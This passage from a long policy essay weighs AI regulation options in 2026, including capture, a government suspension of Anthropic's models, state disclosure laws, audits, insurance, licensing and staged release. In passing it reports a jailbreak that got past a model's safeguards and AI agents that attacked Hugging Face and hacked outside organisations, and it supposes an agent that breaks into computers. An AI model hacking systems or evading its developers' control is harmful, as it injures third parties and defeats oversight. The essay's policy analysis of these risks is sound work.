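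Capture makes regulators too lenient toward established companies, but fear of blame can make them too strict. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the public will blame the agency, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a drug. Dickinson suggests that this imbalance, rather than better judgement, may explain the FDA's caution. Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of that caution. Self-interested officials may therefore write rules that are too weak or too strong, depending on who lobbies them and what the public will blame them for.

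### Dickinson's argument

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, combines these ideas into a case against writing laws for particular technologies:

1. Lawmakers cannot know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it.
2. Large companies shape the rules that lawmakers do write.
3. Officials enforce rules selectively, sometimes for political or personal reasons.
4. Rules outlive the circumstances that prompted them.
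5. General law, such as negligence, fraud and contract, already covers most of the harm, and judges can extend it case by case.
6. Therefore lawmakers should rarely write new law for a new technology, and should keep any changes modest and general.

The premise about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that nobody can collect it. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, a legislature would have to know how the sensors work and how much risk each passenger would accept for a faster journey. Dickinson points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, despite at least a century of interest.

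This is a good argument against rules that try to choose the best trade-off for everyone, but it is weaker against a rule that prevents one identifiable danger. Japan made FTX keep customers' money separate from its own, and it didn't need to know how much risk those customers would accept to do so.

The missing knowledge about frontier AI is also of a different kind, since most test results are held by a few companies rather than scattered among millions of people. Larouche and Yu write that when an authority begins to review an invention, the inventor has almost all the relevant information. The authority also starts late, after the company has spent time and money on the invention, and some information about the risks won't exist until the company runs the required tests. A law can require a company to hand over its test results, though it can't make people state how much risk they would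 accept.

The authority then needs staff who can understand the results. In a 2025 report that Dickinson cites, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found a severe shortage of federal employees with AI expertise. An agency that asks companies to explain their own results is easier for them to capture. But courts have much the same problem in negligence cases, where judges also depend heavily on the developer's documents and engineers.

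### Who writes and enforces the rules

Dickinson's main example of capture is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a campaign to put strong privacy rules to a public vote. Legislators hurried to pass a law first, relying partly on wording and advice from industry lobbyists. The law had vague definitions and helpful exceptions, and small companies bore disproportionate compliance costs. An older example is a 1901 Minnesota law requiring licensed lift attendants in larger cities. The attendants' union soon wanted to bar anyone without a licence from the job.

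Dickinson concedes that the California law still gave people more rights over their data, so a law can be partly captured and still be better than nothing. Companies can also lobby for exemptions from general law. Dickinson criticises Section 230 for giving online companies a protection their offline equivalents lack. He is more consistent here than Thierer, who relies on liability but defends Section 230. The social media record partly supports Dickinson, since ordinary negligence law might have applied to Meta much sooner without Section 230.

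The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act illustrates both selective enforcement and rules that outlive their purpose. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who broke into government computers, and ten years later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act also covered people who exceeded their "authorized access". Once most people used computers at work, a prosecutor could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

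The example also counts against part of Dickinson's solution. He prefers broad standards, such as "reasonable care", to precise rules, because judges can adapt them as technology changes. But the computer law was a problem because its broad wording let prosecutors choose whom to charge. A precise rule goes out of date sooner but leaves an official less room to favour friends and punish enemies. Dickinson could fairly answer that the danger is limited in an ordinary negligence case, because the person who sues must have been injured. But that limit does not apply to the consumer protection laws he also relies on, which government agencies and state attorneys general enforce.

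### Does general law meet the five conditions?

General law works well for some AI harms. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been to prison for bribery. Under the American rules Dickinson describes, a developer could be liable for such a statement if a defective design caused it, or if the developer learned it was false and kept publishing it. The victim can see the statement and knows which company's product generated it, and the company can usually afford the damages.

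| Condition | What general law offers |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can learn of the risk | Lawyers can demand a company's documents, but usually only after an injury |
| Harm can be traced to the developer | Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, if the victim knows whose product it was |
| The law makes the developer pay | Often for fraud and defamation, but courts have not settled many AI injuries |
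| The developer can pay, and soon enough | Damages are limited by what the company owns, and cases can take years |
| People can stop the harm and repair it | A court can order a company to stop, but rarely before anyone is hurt |

Dickinson accepts that opaque AI systems make fault hard to prove. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, it may be impossible to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between them was to blame. He suggests several remedies from existing law, such as presuming carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. In 2013 a federal court let drivers continue their case against Toyota even though their expert could not identify the exact software fault that had made the cars accelerate.

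The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis suggests calling an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose human drivers cause four crashes per million miles and do 90 per cent of the driving, while AI drivers cause one and do the rest. The average is 3.7 crashes. A company whose AI cars caused three would escape liability, even though its cars were three times as dangerous as the average AI driver. The standard would become stricter as AI did more of the driving, with the average falling to 1.3 crashes once AI did 90 per cent.

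These remedies help with tracing harm and making the developer pay, but they do little for the other conditions. Dickinson also suggests that people insure themselves against accidents where fault can't be proved. Insurance would compensate them but give developers no extra reason to prevent the accidents. His argument is weakest for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, the harms that lead people to call for AI laws.

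### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. In the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he asked developers to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review was voluntary, and the order did not define which models it covered. The order also expressly stated that it created no mandatory licence.

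Ten days later, the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and a more widely available model, Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and the White House was worried about Chinese access, according to RANE (2026).

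Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a smaller danger. The company understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had found a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could find them too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

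OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer agreed that the vetting was "not voluntary at all" and worried about what an administration could do to companies it disliked.

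The administration finished its voluntary framework around the end of July but did not publish it. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that all 30 documents it had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure.

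### Capture, overreach or caution?

The case for capture rests mainly on the secret framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while most developers of open models had not. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. But capture explains the June order poorly, because the order harmed one of the largest developers. Stigler's theory also suggests that the leading companies would welcome the rules, but according to Stratfor, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default.

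The evidence of overreach is better. The government never published the order, its legal basis or the evidence behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the department used a 2018 export law, which lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labelled it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

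The order may still have been a sensible precaution. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic claimed the jailbreak was minor, but it had the most to lose if the jailbreak was serious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month, which showed that the general danger from models with strong hacking skills was real.

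If GPT-5.5 could do everything in the report on the jailbreak, as Anthropic says, the government should have either restricted both companies or explained why it treated them differently. If it could not, Anthropic's main defence fails. Outsiders could help settle this by testing the two models against the report, but the report is secret. Until someone publishes it, it is fairest to say that officials used a power nobody could check, perhaps for a good reason.

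The episode supports Dickinson's warning about selective enforcement, but not his remedy. The department appears to have used a law that Congress passed in 2018, before anyone had built such models. Declining to write AI laws would have left that power in place. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, one-off private orders may be the only tool the department has. Dickinson could reply that Congress or the courts should narrow the old law, as the Supreme Court did with the computer law, but that narrowing took 35 years.

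### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

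A company that privately drafts the law it will have to obey is doing what Stigler's theory predicts. Unlicensed evaluators would have the same weakness as More's disinterested experts, because a developer could hire lenient ones. The test for blocking a model is close to Thierer's exception, and neither adequately covers disasters that are unlikely but very large. The government would also need evidence held by the developer.

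However, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved. In June it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order against it did not meet that standard. Even a company that did not want to weaken regulation might ask for a judge after receiving such an order. But a standard high enough to stop arbitrary orders may also stop justified ones.

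Lawmakers could separate these two effects, for example by letting officials block a model for two weeks on reasonable evidence of serious danger and requiring them to persuade a judge if they want longer. A developer that mainly feared arbitrary treatment should find this acceptable, while one that mainly wanted freedom to release would probably still object. The bill was at least a company's attempt to shape its own regulation, though that alone does not amount to regulatory capture. Publication let critics object before Congress had voted.

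### If neither side can be trusted

A permissive default lets the developer decide whether to release a model, while a licensing system lets an official decide. If developers and officials are equally self-interested, their motives don't favor either system. Their self-interest is a reason to make both show their evidence to people who don't share their interests.

Several proposals would put checks on regulators. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the most sensitive tests classified while publishing the threshold that triggers a review, as the government already does when it restricts exports of computer hardware. Developers would then know whether the rules applied to them, and the public could see whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

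An author who favors permissive innovation can answer that outside checkers have motives too, since auditors want repeat business and journalists want readers. Large companies can also afford checks more easily than small ones. The checks on officials worked badly in 2026 because the government could cite secrecy and release nothing. If officials can escape oversight whenever they mention national security, it may be safest to give them less power.

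Reviewers don't all have to be trustworthy, as long as they have different reasons to be wrong. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent of them. If the developer pays both reviewers, they may miss nearly the same 30 per cent.

The argument for giving officials less power is harder to answer. A careless company mainly harms its own customers and the people near them, and a rival can offer something better. A bad rule binds every company at once, and the officials who wrote it rarely face consequences for the damage it does. For most products, this is a good reason to keep the permissive default even if developers are no more trustworthy than regulators. It is a much weaker reason when a product could cause a catastrophe, because a rival's safer model would come too late to prevent it.

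## Which AI rules work without trusting developers' motives?

No AI rule works if every developer lies and nobody can catch them, but some rules depend less on developers' honesty than others. A law that makes developers publish their own test results depends on the honesty of the people who write the reports. Compulsory insurance depends more on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones, and licensing depends more on competent officials. The permissive proposals rely most on developers, because they limit what governments may do before harm occurs and, in some versions, afterwards.

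| Rule | What it needs from the developer | Which condition it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new AI rules | Care without new legal pressure | None |
| Published safety framework | A serious standard and truthful reports | Outsiders can learn of the risk |
| Incident reports | Monitoring that notices incidents, and candour about them | Outsiders can learn of the risk |
| Whistleblower protection | One employee who will speak up | Outsiders can learn of the risk |
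| Independent audit | Complete records | Outsiders can learn of the risk |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Little, if the insurer can inspect | The law makes the developer pay, and it can |
| Licence before release | Complete test results | People can stop the harm, before it starts |
| Staged release | No unannounced changes to the product | People can stop the harm while it is small |

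### The moratorium and federal override

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) asked Congress for a "learning period" with few new AI rules. His moratorium would block any new general AI regulator, new licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability". It would also override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply, and officials could fill gaps, for instance by requiring transparency. Thierer argued that more than 700 federal and state proposals could overwhelm small firms and open-source developers, and that a pause would let officials find out which problems were real.

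Thierer does not define "open-ended liability," and the moratorium's effect depends heavily on what the phrase covers. If it covers only new statutes, the Raines and other families could keep suing OpenAI under ordinary product and negligence law. If it also stops courts from applying strict liability to chatbots, the moratorium would freeze the law before anyone has settled who pays for AI injuries. The narrow reading fits Thierer's argument better because he relies on liability to make developers careful.

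A learning period also needs something to learn from, so Congress would do better to require incident reports even if it banned new licences.

One of Thierer's precedents is less permissive than it sounds. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft. But those passengers must acknowledge the risk in writing, and federal law still requires commercial launch operators to hold a licence and to have insurance, or proof of equivalent funds, against harm to other people. An AI moratorium on the same pattern would let developers sell risky products to informed customers while still requiring them to insure against harm to others.

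Congress has not barred states from enforcing their AI laws. The House approved a ten-year ban on enforcement in 2025, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. None of this is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and state AI laws remain in force until a court or Congress overrides them.

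The threat of a lawsuit may still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC, which opposes federal override, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version is narrower and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, because federal duties would cover those subjects, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. In November,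 Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. The bill went to committee in July, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

### AI sandboxes

A sandbox relaxes the rules only for selected companies. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to a White House office for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Utah set up a state scheme in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes in its member countries.

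Under the European version, a company remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people, but it avoids the Act's fines if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance "in good faith". This is a reasonable arrangement for a company that wants to know whether its hiring software is legal. It does little about a danger that the company has not mentioned and the authority has not thought of, because the plan will not cover it.

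| Proposal | Remedies that remain after harm | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer's moratorium | Existing law, probably including negligence | New AI liability rules and many state AI laws |
| The FRONTIER Act's override (July version) | General law, state rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors | Separate state duties to publish, audit and report |
| A European sandbox | Damages for injured third parties | Fines on companies that follow the plan in good faith |

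Developers remain liable for damages under all three, at least on the narrow reading of Thierer. The assumption that they have an incentive to put safety first therefore still depends on how strong ordinary liability is. None of the three helps when a developer could not pay for the harm, although the FRONTIER Act would add other protections.

### Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of the developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

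California also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, so breaking a safety promise can now be illegal. But the developer chooses what to promise. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. This procedure would not stop a developer from withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The reporting deadlines also rely on the developer, because they help only once it has noticed an incident.

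New York's legislators acknowledged that their law relies on developers' conduct. The text on the New York State Senate site reads, "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The fines add little pressure. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in about 26 minutes. The original law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

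A small fine is enough to make a company file a routine form. It may not be enough to make the company publish bad news. Suppose that including a poor test result in a required report would cost a developer $10 million in sales, and that outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of discovering that it left the result out. The expected fine in New York is at most $500,000, so a developer that considered only the fine would leave it out. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day. If the omission lasted 100 days, the expected fine could reach $50 million, and publishing would be cheaper. (A developer that misleads the public could also face a larger state lawsuit, as Meta did in New Mexico.)

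Whistleblower protection does not depend on the company being honest. If 20 employees know about a hidden danger and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance rises to 88 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the real gain is probably smaller. But a few conscientious employees can still disclose a danger that an indifferent management would not, as Frances Haugen and the Theranos whistleblowers did.

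California mainly protects employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by accident may have to rely on more general laws. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and send quarterly summaries to the directors. The FRONTIER Act does not give whistleblowers a way to report violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises.

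Disclosure rules are the cheapest of the alternatives, and they leave the product on sale. Supporters of permissive rules mainly object that 50 different state versions would be expensive to follow, but that is a better argument for one national disclosure law than for none. Supporters of stricter rules mainly object that disclosing a danger does not remove it, since a developer can truthfully report a serious risk and release the model anyway.

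### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor, which they must do every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

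Such an audit relies less on the developer's good faith than a self-written report does, because the auditor can check the report against the developer's records. But the auditor mainly tests whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Illinois bars the two from having any other financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five years has $15 million at stake, and there are so few large frontier developers that losing one could ruin a specialist firm.

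An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it didn't, and that the factories polluted less. They changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the central fund alone contributed. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

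Illinois could borrow the idea by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act goes only part of the way. It would require each of the largest developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years) to retain an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, but the developer would still choose which one. Congress's auditors would report annually on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. Unlike the Illinois auditor, a verification organisation would judge the safeguards themselves, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

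Audits are expensive, require scarce experts and force developers to show outsiders their secrets. Thierer warns that layers of such checks could kill AI companies by "a thousand cuts". That is plausible for a start-up with ten employees, but the Illinois rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Speed may be a bigger problem, because annual auditors can spend months examining a model that the developer has already replaced.

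### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Audits and disclosure help outsiders learn of a risk, but they don't make anyone pay for it. Strict liability with compulsory insurance is meant to meet the two conditions about payment, and in particular to solve the judgment-proof problem, where a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it causes.

Recall the gas company with $2 billion in assets, which would save only $16 million by building a $40 million wall. Suppose the law makes it strictly liable and requires it to insure against the full $10 billion of harm from a leak. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $240 million without the wall and $160 million with it. The company would build the wall because it would now save $80 million in premiums.

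But if the insurer can't see whether the wall is there, it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will save nothing by building it. Insurance then makes matters worse, because an uninsured company had its own $2 billion at risk. Economists use the term moral hazard for this weaker motive to take care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes insurance as reducing harm only when the insurer's own efforts outweigh moral hazard. To counter it, the insurer can inspect the company, set its premium individually, leave it to pay part of each loss or refuse to cover it until it adopts a safety practice.

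Trout concludes that insurance has most to offer against catastrophes that strike people other than the customers, where the market provides little discipline. But the insurance market probably won't provide it unaided. Insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout therefore recommends a carefully designed mandate that would lead to one specialised insurer for a few large developers, covering the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would also forbid a developer from relying on a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.)

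In Trout's view, the ideal insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own jointly. If four developers shared each other's losses, each would have a financial reason to find out whether the other three were careless. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Since 1975, every reactor operator has had to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance.

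Developers may not be able to buy enough insurance for the largest disasters. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. In the earlier example of an epidemic, adding $50 billion of insurance would increase the amount the company saves by adopting its $1 billion safeguard from $500 million to only $550 million. Insurance could make much more difference for a $20 billion accident, such as an agent disabling hospital computers in several cities, particularly if the developer is a start-up with little money.

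The law is moving slowly towards stricter liability. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, which makes its maker strictly liable for defects. In the United States, a House Democrat released a draft bill in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Max More would probably welcome such reforms, but Thierer's moratorium would rule out many of them.

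### Permission before release

A licence can protect people even from a developer that could never pay damages. But the official who grants it depends on truthful evidence from the developer. Regulators did not get that in Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial. Government testers who run their own experiments on the model would reduce this dependence.

Reviewing a model before release delays its benefits. Suppose a new model would bring its users $30 billion of benefits a year, and a review takes 60 days. The delay would cost them about $5 billion. If the danger is a $16 trillion epidemic, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than about one in 3,200. People who fear AI will think a review easily does that, while others will think the true reduction is close to zero. Nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened, so the dispute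 over licensing is largely about who should bear that uncertainty.

A government can also keep the permissive default but let officials block particular models. Senate negotiators were working on such a bill in September 2026, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and could challenge a block in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models and had not published the bill's text.

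The FRONTIER Act has more detailed limits on officials. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, such as by using export controls as an improvised licence.

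This design depends on officials hearing about the danger in time. The bill's verification organisations would help, because they could see a developer's unredacted records and would have to report an imminent danger. A developer hiding something would therefore have to deceive its verifier as well as the government. However, because the danger must be "imminent", officials might not be able to stop a model whose danger was serious but uncertain or distant.

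### The European Union's duties

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws, though it does not require a licence for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

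The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers make the Act less dependent on developers' honesty than a law that only requires them to publish reports. But developers still do most of the risk assessment, and the Commission needs enough skilled staff to judge whether they have done it well.

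The Act is also hard to apply to models that a developer is still using internally. The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). One likely reason is that the Act's duties apply mainly when a developer places a model on the European market. Companies object that "systemic risk" is too vague for them to know how much testing is enough. They can show compliance by following an official code of practice, though Meta refused to sign it.

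### Utah's prescribing trial

Regulators can also let a product out gradually. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Supervision then loosens in stages:

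1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

A doctor can prevent a mistake in the first stage, but later can only find it after the patient may have used the cream. How much can be learned from the first 500 patients depends on how common the mistakes are. Suppose the AI sometimes prescribes something to which the patient is dangerously allergic, and the doctor always notices.

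| How often the AI makes the mistake | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The trial will therefore almost certainly expose a common fault, but may well miss a rare one. The weekly sample is slow to catch rare faults. If the AI treats 400 patients a week and a doctor checks 20 of them, a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 will turn up in the sample about once every 50 weeks. By then about 20 patients will have received a bad prescription.

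That is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause a rash and the patient would stop using the cream. Patients also benefit from the product from the first day, whereas a licensing system that required a long trial would make them wait. Utah doesn't have to trust Nolla's motives much, as long as the doctors are free to report bad results. If the company chooses and pays the doctors, they face the same temptation as a developer's auditor. The company must also tell the state when it changes the AI, since 500 good results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

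### Could frontier models go through stages?

Copying Utah's numbers would not work because a general-purpose model does millions of different tasks, and the dangerous ones may be very rare. Suppose an agent breaks into someone's computer once in every million tasks. Reviewers who watched its first 10,000 tasks would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing a break-in. If customers then gave the released agent 10 million tasks a day, it would break into about ten computers daily.

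It would make more sense to base the stages on what a mistake could damage:

1. The agent works on a closed network, with no route to the internet.
2. It can visit approved websites, but a person must approve anything it changes there.
3. It acts alone for a few vetted customers, and outside reviewers read all its logs.
4. It acts alone for everyone, and the reviewers read a random sample.

The developer would need an outsider's agreement to move an agent up a stage, and a serious incident would move it back down. These stages would have been relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI had not released. They would be cheaper than stopping development, because the developer could keep earning money from the earlier stages. But a person who must approve thousands of actions a day will start approving them without looking, and the developer would lose time to any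 rival that skipped the stages.

Staged release helps less when the danger comes from a malicious user. Someone who wants help with a virus can wait until the model is available to everyone, and the vetted customers in the third stage will probably never ask for such help, so testers would have to imitate such a user. A developer also can't move an open model back a stage after people have downloaded it, so any staging would have to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

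### The suit to stop development

Without a federal law on any of this, some plaintiffs have turned to consumer law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also claim that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, the same claim that succeeded against Meta in New Mexico.

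The plaintiffs don't need to show that developers have bad motives, but they face legal obstacles. A private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property because of the challenged practice, though California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter that practice. The judge would then have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, without a statute that defines them. No court had ruled on the case by the day after the filing.

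Two earlier requests by states are narrower and look more like licensing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want the company to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge could supervise the order Florida wants by appointing an expert monitor. An order on self-improving models would be much harder to apply, because researchers don't agree on how to establish that a model is aligned.

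The nonprofits' complaint is strong largely because it uses the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. This is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but if candid warnings help plaintiffs win, executives have a reason to stop giving them. A legal duty to disclose risks would make it harder for them to stay silent. Developers may also face legal trouble for slowing down. Bot Mutiny notes that another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Congress could remove that risk by stating which safety agreements between competitors are legal.
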